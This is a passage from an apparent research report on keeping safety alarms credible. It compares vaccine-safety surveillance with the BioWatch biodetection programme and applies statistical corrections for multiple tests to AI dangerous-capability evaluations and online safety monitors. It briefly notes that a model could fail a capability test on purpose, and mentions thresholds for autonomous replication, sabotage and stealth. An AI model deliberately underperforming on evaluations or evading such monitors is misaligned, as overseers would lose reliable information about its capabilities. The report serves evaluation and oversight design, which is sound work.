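The checks are biased toward dismissing signals, because researchers run them only after a signal appears. Someone who tries enough comparison groups may eventually find one that makes a real risk disappear. Bad data can also hide a risk, so that no signal appears and nobody checks. When Davis's team first tried the approach on old records, changes in how health plans recorded seizures made a newer, safer whooping-cough vaccine look more dangerous than the one it replaced.

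### Confirming the link between MMRV and seizures

The true signal concerned MMRV, a single injection against measles, mumps, rubella and varicella (chickenpox). A federal advisory committee had preferred it to separate MMR and varicella vaccines. After about 43,000 doses, the Datalink detected roughly twice as many febrile seizures (convulsions brought on by fever) as expected with separate injections.

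*Measles-Mumps-Rubella-Varicella Combination Vaccine and the Risk of Febrile Seizures* (Klein, Fireman and colleagues, 2010) describes how the researchers confirmed the alarm. They first looked at timing. Seizures clustered seven to ten days after vaccination, the same period in which earlier studies had found fevers and seizures after other measles vaccines. Seizures did not cluster this way after the varicella vaccine alone.

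The original signal relied on past seizure rates, so they next compared 83,107 children who received MMRV with 376,354 who received the two vaccines separately on the same day. Seizure risk in the seven-to-ten-day window was 1.98 times as high with MMRV. Another analysis compared each child's risk in that window with the same child's risk at other times, which removes lasting differences between children, and found a ratio of 1.92.

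Trained reviewers who did not know which vaccine a child had received also read the charts. Of 451 recorded seizures with usable charts, 94% were real and 87% were febrile. The confirmation rate was about the same for both groups, so miscoding could not explain the difference.

The Datalink's final analysis had about twice as many MMRV doses as the original, but it included the original data, so it was only partly a new test. A separate study by Jacobsen and colleagues found an increase on days 5 to 12, which provided more independent support.

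The response was proportionate to the danger of one extra febrile seizure for every 2,300 doses. The advisory committee dropped its preference for MMRV in 2008 after hearing the preliminary evidence. The CDC later recommended separate injections for the first dose unless parents preferred the combination, so the vaccine remained available.

The Datalink isn't always first to find a danger. According to *Recommendations to Enable Broader Use of Real‐World Evidence to Inform Decision‐Making*, individual case reports in Israel and the United States first revealed the link between some COVID-19 vaccines and heart inflammation in young men. The Datalink's planned analyses then helped assess the link.

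### BioWatch and the harmless relatives of a dangerous germ

President George W. Bush announced BioWatch in January 2003, and the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) had air samplers in place within 80 days. By 2015, the program had about 600 samplers in more than 30 cities and cost nearly $87 million a year, according to *DHS Should Not Pursue BioWatch Upgrades or Enhancements* (2015), a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO. Staff collect the filters by hand and take them to a laboratory, which tests them for DNA from five dangerous agents. If one test is positive, the laboratory runs several more for the same agent. If these are positive too, it declares a "BioWatch Actionable Result", which can come up to 36 hours after a sampler catches the agent.

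The laboratories declared 149 of these results between 2003 and 2014, and none came from an attack or a threat to public health. If 600 samplers had each produced one filter a day throughout, the false alarm rate would be about one per 18,000 filters. Few AI evaluations could match that rate, but the programme's precision was still zero because it ran so many tests for such a rare event.

Repeating the laboratory tests did not help much, because the later tests had the same weakness as the first. Most of the alarms came from tests for *Francisella tularensis*, the bacterium that causes tularaemia, or rabbit fever. GAO reports that experts traced these alarms to a harmless relative that lives in the environment. Before BioWatch, scientists had no reason to find out how common such relatives were. Like an AI benchmark that tests textbook knowledge, the DNA tests tested for something easier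 to measure than the danger itself.

DHS tightened the criteria for a positive result in 2011 and introduced new tests over the next 16 months, including one designed to separate harmless *Francisella* from the dangerous kind. After the last change, in December 2012, there were no more alarms through 2014. GAO did not analyse whether the changes caused the decline, and the yearly number of alarms had varied widely before. Stricter criteria can also make a test less sensitive. No one knows whether the changes made BioWatch more likely to miss an attack, because DHS had never defined how well the system needed to perform and it can't be tested by releasing a live pathogen over a city.

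### How officials responded

A BioWatch alarm goes to a local committee of health officials, emergency workers and others, who decide with federal partners whether there is a danger and how to respond. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. system to detect bioterrorism can’t be counted on, government watchdog finds* (2015) reports that officials considered closing the National Mall in Washington after a false alarm in 2005. In the cases it describes, health authorities disregarded the alarm, sometimes after hours of tense discussion.

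These were overrides, and as far as anyone knows they were correct. They don't look like the simplest form of alarm fatigue, since people who argue for hours are still paying attention. Confidence still suffered, though. HSToday describes state and local officials as exasperated, and Scientific American's *U.S. Bioterror Detection Program Comes Under Scrutiny* reports that some health officials hesitated to rely on the programme, while others still considered it useful. No survey shows how common either view was.

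DHS officials argued that BioWatch's alarms weren't false positives, since the system had detected something that was really in the air. Scientists at the CDC disagreed and called all 149 false positives. The DHS defence is reasonable if a test finds small amounts of a dangerous germ that occurs naturally, but much weaker if the test mistakes a harmless relative for the dangerous species. In either case, an official deciding whether to close the National Mall needs to know whether there has been an attack, and on that question the alarm was false. A developer could make the same mistake by defending a capability alarm as correct because the model really did score above the threshold.

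BioWatch still appears to be operating. DHS cancelled an automated version in 2014, and GAO's *DHS Exploring New Methods to Replace BioWatch* (2021) describes a later plan to replace BioWatch with a combination of technologies called BD21. *Why Is It So Hard to Talk About Biological Preparedness?* (Mauroni, November 2026) responds to a New York Times article that criticised the government for doing too little to modernise and expand BioWatch.

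DHS now wants to detect unfamiliar threats as well as known ones. Newsroom America's *DHS S&T Names Eight Finalists* (2026) describes a prize competition for algorithms that search all the genetic material in environmental samples, rather than looking for a fixed list of germs. This could reduce misses, since BioWatch can't detect an agent it doesn't test for. It could also make false alarms much harder to control. A harmless relative of a single bacterium caused years of false alarms, and an open-ended search would pick up many unfamiliar organisms.

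### Why one programme kept its credibility

Researchers at the Vaccine Safety Datalink worried from the start that false signals would overwhelm them. Davis says they dismissed most of the nine signals fairly quickly, and the US Food and Drug Administration later adopted the general model for monitoring drugs. Several differences between the Datalink and BioWatch could explain why the Datalink's false signals were easier to manage.

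| | Vaccine Safety Datalink | BioWatch |
|---|---|---|
| Alarms | 10 in three years, 1 true | 149 in 12 years, none true |
| Who investigates | The research team | Local officials with federal partners |
| Pressure to decide | Time for several rounds of analysis | Hours, in case people need treatment |
| Evidence for checking | Years of linked medical records | More laboratory tests and little history |
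| Usual cause of false alarms | Several, most with a different remedy | Mainly one, which lasted for years |

The Datalink's greatest advantage was probably that its team could check signals privately. According to Yih and colleagues, the team resolved nine of its ten signals internally and reported only the true one to outsiders, so health officials did not receive a series of false alarms. By contrast, local officials who received BioWatch alarms had to consider an emergency response before anyone could be sure what had happened.

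The Datalink had also shown that it could find a real danger. Its method detected the rotavirus vaccine's side effect in a test on old records, and later detected a problem with the MMRV vaccine in actual use. BioWatch's record is poor partly because there has never been an attack for it to detect. Even a perfect system would have had no true alarms.

Like the Datalink, AI developers can investigate an alarm before outsiders must act, and they already use some of the same checks. Google DeepMind's experts read transcripts much as the Datalink's reviewers read charts, and OpenAI tested Astra on newly disclosed flaws to rule out memorised answers. But Davis also attributes the Datalink's success to stable funding and to investigators' freedom from outside pressure. A developer investigating its own product has a financial reason to find that an alarm was false, and it could use the same privacy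 that protected the Datalink's credibility to hide a bad decision.

The two programmes differed in all these ways at once, so comparing them can't show which difference mattered most. Stable funding alone is an unlikely explanation, since BioWatch also kept a large budget for years. The evidence about trust is also uneven, because it comes mostly from journalists in BioWatch's case and from people who built or ran the system in the Datalink's. Neither case shows what BioWatch's local committees would have done if the 150th alarm had been a real attack.

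## Statistical methods that limit false alarms, and what they miss

The Vaccine Safety Datalink kept chance signals rare by requiring stronger evidence than it would have needed for a single look at the data. An AI developer can do the same for a set of indicators, but it will then miss some real capabilities unless it collects more data.

The example with 24 indicators can show how large this drawback is. Suppose each test compares a model's score with the level a harmless model would reach, and luck typically moves a score by one standard error. An alarm sounds when a score is at least 1.645 standard errors above that level, which happens by luck for 5% of harmless models. If a model has the capability and its true ability is three standard errors above the harmless level, the test catches it 91% of the time.

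Most of the methods use p-values. A p-value here is the chance that a harmless model would score at least as high as the model under test. A score 1.645 standard errors above a harmless model's expected score has a p-value of 5%, and one three standard errors above it has a p-value of 0.13%.

### Bonferroni and Holm

The Bonferroni method limits the family-wise false-alarm rate, which is the chance of at least one false alarm, by dividing the limit equally among the tests. With 24 indicators and a 5% limit, an indicator raises an alarm only if its p-value is below 5%/24, or about 0.21%. The limit holds however the indicators depend on one another, because the chance of at least one false alarm can't exceed the sum of the 24 individual chances.

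A score now has to be almost 2.9 standard errors too high to raise an alarm, so the chance of catching the capability in the example drops from 91% to about 55%.

The loss of power also depends on which tests the developer groups together for correction. If it treated all 96 tests in a year as one family, power would drop to 39%. *Revealing Side Effects of Using Style Features on Conversational Agents* (2026), a study of how asking a chatbot for one style changes others, divided 2,496 tests into 16 families of 156 and corrected each family separately. One result, that asking a Llama model to be professional made it less friendly, had a p-value of 0.25%. Multiplying by 156 gave an adjusted p-value of 39%, so the result was no longer statistically significant. The study warns that failing the correction is not evidence that an effect is absent. Likewise, an indicator that narrowly misses the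 Bonferroni threshold does not show that the model lacks the dangerous capability.

Holm's procedure, described in the FDA's guidance on multiple endpoints, recovers a little power with the same guarantee. The developer sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the smallest with 5%/24. If it is below that threshold, the indicator raises an alarm and the developer compares the next p-value with 5%/23, then 5%/22, and so on until one is too large. That one and all the larger ones raise no alarm. If three indicators have already raised alarms, the chance of detecting a fourth capability in the example rises from 55% to 57%, but there is no improvement for a model with only one dangerous capability.

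Hochberg's procedure uses the same cut-offs as Holm's but starts from the largest p-value. If two indicators have p-values of 3% and 4%, Holm's raises no alarm because 3% is above 2.5%, while Hochberg's raises both because 4% is below 5%. Unlike Bonferroni's and Holm's, Hochberg's guarantee can fail if the tests are negatively correlated.

Resampling methods estimate from the data how scores vary together, and loosen the cut-off accordingly. If every pair of the 24 scores had a correlation of 0.8, a cut-off adjusted for that correlation would hold the family-wise rate at 5% with about 73% power. Power is likely to be lower in practice, because the chance errors on different tests are probably close to independent.

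*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) compared ten corrections, and no correction, in simulated evaluations of 3 to 20 models or prompts. It defined power as the chance of showing that the best model or prompt was significantly better than every other.

| Correction | Power, pass/fail scores | Power, continuous scores |
|---|---|---|
| Bonferroni | 21.0% | 39.3% |
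| Holm | 21.9% | 40.5% |
| Shaffer (a refinement of Holm for pairwise comparisons) | 22.8% | 41.6% |
| Romano–Wolf (resampling) | 22.8% | 41.5% |

Arawjo recommends Romano–Wolf for tests with at least 30 items and Shaffer for smaller ones, but the four corrections differ by little more than two percentage points. A developer that wants to control the family-wise error rate would gain far more from adding test items than from using a more sophisticated correction.

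### Unequal error budgets

The Bonferroni correction allows unequal shares, so the developer can give a more severe danger a larger share, provided the shares still add up to 5%.

Suppose four of the 24 indicators concern biological weapons, and the developer gives them 40% of the total. Each then has a cut-off of 0.5%, and its power rises from 55% to 66%. The other 20 share the rest, with a cut-off of 0.15% each, and their power drops only to 51%. That seems a good trade if missing a biological capability would be much worse than missing one of the others.

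The FDA says that drug companies should fix such weights in advance, taking into account clinical importance and the likelihood of success. Otherwise, a company would be tempted to move error budget toward a test that nearly succeeded. An AI developer would need the same rule because it could make an unwelcome alarm disappear by moving budget away from the test that raised it.

### Testing in a fixed order or by domain

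Testing in a fixed sequence avoids dividing the 5%. The developer orders the tests beforehand and runs each at the full 5%, but continues to the next only if the previous one raised an alarm. On a safe model, there can be no false alarm unless the first test raises one, so the family-wise rate stays at 5% however long the sequence is.

This could suit a domain where tests build on one another, such as single hacking skills followed by complete attacks. With six domains, each sequence would get a sixth of the false-alarm budget, or 0.83%. The first test in a domain would then have 73% power, compared with 55% under Bonferroni. If an alarm also required a second independent test to cross its threshold, power would fall to 53%.

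In a strict sequence, a result doesn't count if an earlier test wasn't significant. In the FDA's example, the first result has a p-value of 0.59 and the second 0.001, so the second is discarded, although Bonferroni would have accepted it. The equivalent for an AI developer is a model that refuses to answer a quiz about hacking and then breaks into a simulated network. The quiz result is no reason to ignore the break-in, so a strict sequence is a poor rule for deciding whether a model is safe. It's more useful for deciding which expensive tests to run next.

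Gatekeeping applies the same idea to groups of tests. Under a serial rule, the next group counts only if every test in the previous group succeeded. Under a parallel rule, one success is enough, but the first group needs its own correction. Drug-safety researchers often group side effects by body system. According to *Statistical methods leveraging the hierarchical structure of adverse events for signal detection*, a typical method represents each group by its smallest p-value, adjusts the p-values, and flags a side effect only if its own result and its group's result are both strong enough.

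A developer could instead combine the tests in each domain into one score, leaving six tests to correct for rather than 24. This works for broad capabilities but can hide narrow ones. If a capability raised all four independent scores in a domain by three standard errors, their average would rise by six of its own standard errors, and the developer would almost certainly catch it. If the capability raised only one score, the average would rise by 1.5 standard errors, and the developer would have just a 19% chance of catching it.

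### Limiting the share of alarms that are false

A panel that investigates every alarm may be able to tolerate a few false ones if most are true. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure limits the false discovery rate, the expected share of alarms that are false. To hold it at 5%, the developer again sorts the p-values, but now the cut-off for the smallest is 5% × 1/24, for the second smallest 5% × 2/24, and so on. The developer then finds the largest p-value below its own cut-off, and raises an alarm for that indicator and every indicator with a smaller p-value.

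The next table shows five invented results. The other 19 indicators have larger p-values.

| Rank | p-value | Holm cut-off | Benjamini–Hochberg cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10% | 0.21% | 0.21% |
| 2 | 0.45% | 0.22% | 0.42% |
| 3 | 0.50% | 0.23% | 0.63% |
| 4 | 0.80% | 0.24% | 0.83% |
| 5 | 3.00% | 0.25% | 1.04% |

Without a correction, all five results would raise alarms. With the Holm method, only one does. With Benjamini–Hochberg, four do, including the second, whose p-value is above its own cut-off. It is included because two results with larger p-values are below theirs.

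The difference can be much larger with hundreds of tests. In *Large scale meta-analysis of preclinical toxicity data for target characterisation*, 364 associations between drug targets and tissue damage were significant before correction, and only 38 remained significant after Bonferroni correction. The researchers wanted a list of leads worth pursuing, so limiting the share of false leads made more sense than trying to avoid any at all.

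For a safe model, though, the procedure allows no higher an error rate than Bonferroni. Every alarm on a safe model is false, so the false discovery rate equals the family-wise rate, as *Controlling type I error rates in multi-arm clinical trials* notes. The procedure gains power over Bonferroni only when a model has several dangerous capabilities. If it has only one, the cut-off is nearly the same. If it had six, each three standard errors above the harmless level, the procedure would catch about three quarters of them, compared with 55% under Bonferroni.

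Its usual guarantee requires the tests to be independent or positively dependent, which is plausible for capability scores. But it limits only the average share of discoveries that are false. Robertson, Wason and Ramdas (2022), in *Online multiple hypothesis testing*, point out that the actual share can be far from this average when tests are few or strongly correlated. They suggest limiting the probability that the share exceeds a chosen level. With two dozen overlapping indicators, a developer could meet a 5% false discovery rate and still occasionally send its panel half a dozen alarms that were all false.

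### Tests that keep arriving

Benjamini–Hochberg also needs all the p-values at once, but a developer tests one model, decides whether to release it, and tests another a few months later. If the developer reran the procedure each time on all the p-values so far, the cut-offs would change, and an alarm about a model already released could appear or disappear because of results from a different model.

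The simplest online method, alpha-spending, sets a total error budget for all future tests and gives each test a part of it. Suppose a developer allocates half of its 5% budget to the first model, a quarter to the second and so on, and splits each model's share among 24 indicators. In the running example, power is 47% for the first model and under 10% for the eighth. A developer that releases four models a year would therefore have little chance of detecting a dangerous capability after two years, when its models were becoming more dangerous.

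In alpha-investing, each test uses up some of the budget and each alarm restores some, because a higher total number of alarms allows more false ones at the same false discovery rate. *Online False Discovery Rate Control for LORD & SAFFRON* (2021) describes two popular successors that work on this principle. The approach suits a website that runs thousands of experiments and regularly finds improvements, but it suits capability testing badly, because a long run of safe models would drain the budget and leave the tests least sensitive when the first dangerous model arrived. False alarms also refill the budget, since nothing in the procedure separates them from true ones.

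Another problem is that most proofs for these methods assume independent tests, as Robertson and colleagues note. AI developers reuse the same questions on successive versions of similar models, so questions that happen to suit one version can raise the scores of them all.

A developer has little reason to insist on a false-alarm limit that lasts forever. At four models a year, a fresh 5% budget for each model would produce a false alarm on about one safe model every five years. A safety panel could tolerate that, and the tests wouldn't lose power over time.

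### E-values

E-values handle repeated looks at the data and overlapping tests better than p-values do. Ramdas and Wang (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing with E-values*, define an e-value as a non-negative statistic whose expected value is at most 1 if there is no effect. *E-values as statistical evidence* (2026) describes it as the winnings from a bet that should not make money on average if the model is harmless.

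Suppose a harmless model would solve at most 10% of a set of hacking tasks. An evaluator starts with $1, triples the money whenever the model solves a task, loses two ninths of it whenever the model fails, and raises an alarm if it reaches $20. At a 10% success rate, the money would stay the same on average. If the model is harmless, the chance of an alarm is at most 5%, however often the evaluator checks and whenever they stop. Six successes in 20 attempts would bring the money to about $21.60 and raise an alarm. Five would leave $5.60, and the evaluator could continue with more tasks. The Datalink's maxSPRT boundary, by contrast, limits false alarms only over a surveillance period that researchers fix in advance.

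With 24 indicators, the Bonferroni bar is 24 times as high, or $480. If the model really solves 30% of the tasks, reaching that bar would take roughly 40 attempts instead of 20.

An e-value version of Benjamini–Hochberg, called e-BH, would raise an alarm for one indicator with an e-value of at least 480, for two with at least 240 each, or for six with at least 80 each. It limits the false discovery rate however the indicators depend on one another. Researchers are adapting e-values to tests that arrive over time. *SCORE* (2026), for example, compares each new e-value with a threshold that depends on the remaining error budget, without restrictive assumptions about dependence.

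These guarantees reduce statistical power. Under one standard conversion, a p-value of 0.1% becomes an e-value of only about 16, which is too low to raise an alarm at the 5% level even from a single test. *The Exact Ville Identity with Applications to E-Values* (2026) shows that the usual threshold, such as an e-value of 20 for a 5% error rate, is stricter than necessary when testing has a known end. A developer that will run exactly 50 tasks and check the results once would do better with an ordinary test.

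In *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control*, Madras, Wang and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind had AI agents search for patterns in the behaviour of other models. For example, they looked for dishes for which a model writes longer recipes in French than in English. When the agents relied on their own judgement, the estimated false discovery rate was at least 40% for every search method and close to 100% for some.

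The researchers then had each method use half of its queries to search and the other half to test its candidates on fresh outputs, and applied e-BH with a 10% limit on the false discovery rate. The rate fell to around that level, but the methods made 36% fewer true discoveries on average for the same total number of queries.

Part of the loss came from having to fix the maximum number of hypotheses in advance. In a safety framework, allowing for 48 indicators but running only 24 would double the threshold for a single alarm from 480 to 960. The team's method, DISCO, corrects only for the hypotheses it tests. To keep this correction valid, it shows the searching agent only a broad range for each e-value, never the model's outputs, and stops testing a hypothesis once the e-value is high enough or a fixed number of rounds is complete. DISCO made more true discoveries than comparable methods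 with the same 10% limit.

Madras and colleagues had no list of correct answers, so they judged each discovery by whether it held up across 100 new queries. They note that a pattern may still depend on how the prompts were generated.

E-values are not always worth the trouble. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) studied monitors that check a model's answer as it appears and may raise an alarm at any step. Its method uses one threshold for every step, set so that only an acceptable share of past answers labelled safe by people or another model would have crossed it at any point. This limits false alarms over the whole answer without correcting for the number of steps.

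On mathematics problems, the simple threshold flagged wrong answers about halfway through. More complex monitors based on e-values caught more of them, but much later. All the monitors depended on the quality of their input signal. When the researchers replaced a specialised checking model with the answering model's own confidence, power at a 30% false-alarm rate dropped from over 90% to about 50%.

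A developer would struggle to set capability thresholds this way. At a false-alarm limit of 5%, the simplest version of the method needs at least 19 examples known to be safe. If each example is a whole model rather than one answer, a developer releasing four models a year would need almost five years to collect them. The examples must also resemble the new case, and older models don't closely resemble the next one.

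### Retesting only the flagged indicators

All these methods apply a stricter standard to data from one round of testing. A developer can instead run the 24 tests with the original 5% cut-off, retest only the indicators that raise an alarm, and confirm an alarm only if the retest also crosses the cut-off.

If the retest uses a fresh sample of the same size, a harmless model has a 5% × 5%, or 0.25%, chance of being flagged in both rounds on any one indicator. Over 24 independent indicators, the family-wise rate is 5.8%. Even if the indicators depend on one another, the rate can't exceed 6% as long as chance errors in the two rounds are independent. A real capability in the example also has to be detected in both rounds, and the probability of that is 0.91 × 0.91, or about 83%.

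The next table compares this with the alternatives. It counts a test with a doubled sample as two tests.

| Method | Safe models with a false alarm | Real capability caught | Average tests per safe model |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 71% | 91% | 24 |
| Bonferroni | 5% | 55% | 24 |
| Bonferroni, all samples doubled | 5% | 92% | 48 |
| Retest flagged indicators | 6% | 83% | 25.2 |
| Retest flagged indicators with doubled samples | 6% | 91% | 26.4 |

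Doubling every sample gives Bonferroni excellent power but also doubles the cost of testing. A persuasion study with 600 people, for example, would need another 600 for every model. Retesting adds only 5% to the cost for a safe model, because on average only 1.2 indicators need it. If the retests use samples twice as large, they give nearly the same power as doubling every sample, at about half the total cost.

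A retest adds time just before a release, when the developer has least to spare. It also needs new challenges, because rerunning the same 12 reduces the effect of luck in the model's attempts but not in the choice of challenges. Writing 12 new ones may take experts weeks, so it would be sensible to prepare a reserve set before testing starts and keep it out of the model's training data.

The developer also has to fix the number of retests in advance. If it keeps retesting an alarm until one result comes out clean, an alarm for a real capability stands only if every test detects the capability. The chance of that drops to 76% after two retests and 63% after four. Whoever decides how to respond needs to know how many retests there were.

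### When the test itself is biased

Retesting fails to weed out a false alarm if it came from a flaw in the test rather than luck. Suppose a harmless model has memorised enough textbook biology to score three standard errors above the level the developer expected. If this sets off an alarm, a retest has a 91% chance of confirming it, the same as if a real capability had raised the score by that much. BioWatch's repeated DNA tests had the same problem.

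When a test is biased, larger samples make false alarms more likely. With a bias of two standard errors, a test using the Bonferroni correction gives a false alarm 19% of the time. Doubling the sample shrinks the standard error but not the bias, so the false-alarm rate rises to 49%, and with enough data it approaches 100%.

An AI model that grades answers can bias the results, for instance by favouring longer answers. In simulations, Arawjo found that grades that agreed closely with human ratings could still produce many false positives. For ratings on a five-point scale, the risk was highest when agreement was around 0.8 to 0.9 on common measures, a level researchers usually call almost perfect. The remedy was to have people grade a random subset, estimate the grader's bias from it, and correct the full results. This correction makes the scores match human ratings, but it can't show whether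 the questions measure a dangerous capability.

Drug-safety researchers use negative controls, comparisons where there should be no effect, to estimate bias in the whole test. *Empirical-Null Calibration Challenges Comparative CNS Safety Signals for Androgen-Receptor Pathway Inhibitors* re-examined reports of brain and nervous system side effects for four drugs. It used 18 controls to estimate the size and variability of that bias. After the 32 comparisons of interest were adjusted for it and Benjamini–Hochberg was applied, none remained significant at the 5% level.

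An AI developer could measure how often its tests raise false alarms by running them on models that it is confident lack the capability. The most useful models for this would have as much general knowledge as the new model but lack the dangerous skill, and such models may not exist. Without them, the developer needs to retest the new model with a different kind of test, as Google DeepMind did when it followed its single-skill challenges with tests of complete attacks.

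### Whether to correct at all

Vaccaro and colleagues argue in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* that safety research should reverse the usual priorities of behavioural science, because overlooking a model that helps someone cause a catastrophe is worse than raising a false alarm. They want studies of how much a model helps people do harm to have at least 95% power to detect the smallest effect that matters. They also want lenient corrections for multiple tests, since strict ones such as Bonferroni can hide real risks, and recommend reporting results both with and without correction.

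Drug regulators take a similar view of side effects. *Statistical Principles for Clinical Trials*, international guidance that the FDA adopted in 1998, says that adjusting for the number of safety tests is appropriate but that misses are "usually of more concern". It also advises care in interpreting statistically significant results that lack this adjustment.

*Addressing common inferential mistakes when failing to reject the null-hypothesis* adds another objection to correction. The 5% error rate doesn't show what share of positive results are false, and a correction that lowers power may discard many true ones.

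The case for leniency is strong if every alarm gets a full response. Suppose a real capability lies behind 2% of the indicator results. Compared with no correction, Bonferroni avoids about 6.5 false alarms for each additional capability it misses. Applying no correction is therefore better if a miss is more than about 6.5 times as bad as a false alarm, as it surely is for a weapon that could kill thousands of people.

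But people may ignore some alarms, and a true alarm that they ignore is also a miss. In the example, uncorrected tests catch 91% of capabilities and Bonferroni catches 55%, so uncorrected tests lose their advantage over Bonferroni if the extra false alarms make people act on about 39% fewer of the true ones, which would be a large effect. Retesting catches 83%, so a drop of only 9% would remove the advantage over retesting.

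The next table shows an extreme case of the cry-wolf effect. It assumes that people match their response rate to the share of alarms that are true, as most participants did in the laboratory study by Bliss and colleagues, and that they choose at random which alarms to answer.

| Method | Precision if 2% of results reflect a real capability | Capabilities caught and acted on at 2% | Capabilities caught and acted on at 50% |
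|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 27% | 25% | 86% |
| Bonferroni | 84% | 47% | 55% |
| Retest flagged indicators | 87% | 73% | 83% |

A safety panel with weeks to examine each alarm should do much better than this, and the air traffic controllers did, even though almost half of their alerts were false. So Vaccaro and colleagues are probably right where reviewers have time to check every alarm, or where the response is easy or automatic, such as leaving existing safeguards on. They are also right once dangerous capabilities become common, because most alarms are then true without any correction. The case for correcting is strongest when dangerous capabilities are rare, the response is burdensome, and overworked reviewers have started to discount alarms.

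Much of the disagreement also disappears if the developer can collect more data. To reach the 95% power that Vaccaro and colleagues recommend, a Bonferroni design with 24 indicators needs about 88% more data than an uncorrected one. For automated tests, that may take only some extra computing time. For a laboratory trial with novices, it could take months, so it seems better to apply a lenient threshold first and then run a larger trial of the flagged capability, with temporary safeguards in place until the second trial is finished.

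## Procedures that keep alarms credible and overrides accountable

A developer that raises an alarm on weak evidence and then runs a larger trial has to decide what to do with the model while it waits for the results. If its only options are a full response or none, the people in charge will spend the weeks of the trial arguing about whether the alarm is true, which they can't yet know.

### Matching the response to the evidence

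Suppose releasing a model with a dangerous cyber capability and no safeguards would do 100 units of harm. The next table lists four possible responses to an alarm, with invented losses for each in the same units.

| Response | Cost | Harm that remains if the capability is real | Best if the chance of the capability is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log the result | 0 | 100 | Under 2% |
| Monitor use and retest | 1 | 50 | 2% to 13% |
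| Limit access to vetted users | 5 | 20 | 13% to 80% |
| Withhold the model | 17 | 5 | Over 80% |

The best response has the lowest total of burden and expected harm, where expected harm is the harm remaining after the response multiplied by the chance that the capability is real. At a 27% chance, limiting access totals 10.4, compared with 18.35 for withholding the model and 27 for doing nothing. A developer that could only log the result or withhold the model would only log any alarm with less than an 18% chance of being true. With less burdensome responses available, it would act on most of those alarms too.

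Grading matters much less for the worst dangers. If the harm were 100 times as great and the costs stayed the same, withholding the model would be the best choice at any chance above 0.8%, so nearly every alarm would justify withholding it.

Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) use a similar calculation in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, in which a model's expected harm depends on how the developer releases it. Access for everyone through the developer's own service counts as 1, restricted access as less, and publishing the model's weights can count as more. They acknowledge that the evidence is weakest on how much each restriction helps, so a real version of the table would rest partly on guesses.

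Developers already use graded responses to some alarms. In 2024 Anthropic turned its threshold for autonomous replication (a model's ability to copy itself and adapt without help) into a checkpoint. Reaching it would trigger more testing and faster preparation, but would no longer trigger stronger safeguards. In February 2026 Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached its threshold for automated research, but admitted that ruling this out was increasingly difficult and more subjective than it would like. It still published a report on the model's sabotage risks, similar to the document the threshold would have required, so it carried out part of the response without first settling whether the alarm was true.

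### Alarms with more than one level

A panel can match its response to the evidence only if the alarm shows how strong the evidence is. A likelihood alarm display does this with several levels that show how probable the danger is. In *Likelihood Alarm Displays* (1988), Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz had participants track a target while judging whether sets of numbers came from a signal or from noise. An automated monitor showed how likely a signal was, using colours or a synthetic voice. The displays helped participants divide their attention between the tasks and did not necessarily add to their mental load.

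Later tests of the benefit had mixed results. In a simulated cockpit task with student pilots, Wickens and Colcombe (2007) found that an alert with three levels was no better than one with two. Wiczorek and Manzey (2014), in *Supporting Attention Allocation in Multitask Environments*, found that people trusted likelihood alarms more than ordinary ones, complied with them more, and did better on both of their tasks. They did best when they could also check the underlying data. These were short laboratory tasks, so they are weak evidence about a panel that has weeks to decide. But LeClerc's road-salting students also did better when they saw the chance of a freeze, and showing a panel a probability takes almost no effort, although estimating it is hard.

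Google DeepMind's tracked capability levels, introduced in April 2026, grade models by the severity of the harm they could do. Flynn, King and Dragan (2025), in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*, a post updated that month, describe them as a way to spot less extreme risks sooner. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an analysis by a researcher at GovAI, explains that a model reaches a tracked level if it could do "significant" harm. It reaches a critical level, the company's term for a capability threshold, if it could do "severe" harm. Reaching either level triggers assessment and safeguards in proportion to the harm. Google DeepMind has two tracked levels so far, one for weapons of mass destruction and one for stealth and situational awareness.

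A panel needs to know both how severe the harm would be, which tracked levels describe, and how strong the evidence is, which likelihood alarms describe. A 90% chance of significant harm and a 10% chance of severe harm may call for different safeguards. The GovAI analysis welcomes the new levels but notes that the framework does not explain how significant harm differs from severe harm in practice. Without that explanation, a panel under pressure could settle a hard case by labeling the harm significant rather than severe.

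More levels can also mean more alarms. In the example with 24 indicators, suppose the developer adds a lower level that 20% of harmless models reach on each test, below the existing one that 5% reach. A harmless model would set off an average of 4.8 flags instead of 1.2, and 99.5% of harmless models would set off at least one if the indicators were independent. A level added above the existing one would produce no new flags, only mark some existing ones as stronger. A lower level is worth having if the response is automatic, such as logging the result or keeping a monitor on, but a panel that had to meet about every flag would meet four times as often.

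### A complete record for one indicator

Process plants record why each alarm exists and how the operator should respond. An AI developer could do the same for each indicator. The next table shows an invented record for a test of cyberattack capability.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Threat | A model that lets a small criminal group break into well-defended company networks |
| Measurement | 20 complete simulated attacks, one attempt at each |
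| Capability threshold | A true ability to solve about 12 of 20, by expert estimate |
| Alert threshold | 7 of 20 solved |
| Required action | Limit cyber functions to vetted users within two days; test the model on 40 reserve attacks |
| Time available | Three months |
| Owner | The head of cyber evaluation, by name, with a named deputy |
| Known blind spots | No human defenders on the simulated networks; a model could fail on purpose |
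| Grounds for removal | A harder test would have caught every model that this one caught, according to a rerun on saved results |

The alert threshold should leave enough time to respond, as with an overflow alarm on a tank. If new models solve about one more attack each month and the developer needs three months to build full safeguards, the developer needs a warning by the time a model can truly solve 9 of 20.

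Alerting only at 9 solved attacks would be too late, because luck affects the score. If the attacks are independent, a model with a true success rate of 45%, or 9 in 20, has only a 59% chance of solving at least 9, but an 87% chance of solving at least 7. Lowering the alert threshold to 7 raises the false-alarm rate for a much weaker model, with a true success rate of 20%, from 1% to 9%. That is above the 5% average in the main example, so some other indicators would need rates below 5% to keep that average.

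A run of false alarms would be a good reason to improve an indicator's test or reconsider its alert threshold, but not to remove the indicator, because the threat would still need one.

The full record is a proposal, although developers publish parts of it. Anthropic publishes Risk Reports every three to six months, and its policy requires them to describe each threat, the evidence and the safeguards. The reports are organised by threat and don't have to name an owner or a time limit for each test. According to the GovAI analysis, Google DeepMind's framework does not specify who is responsible for which decisions.

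### Who may proceed despite an alarm

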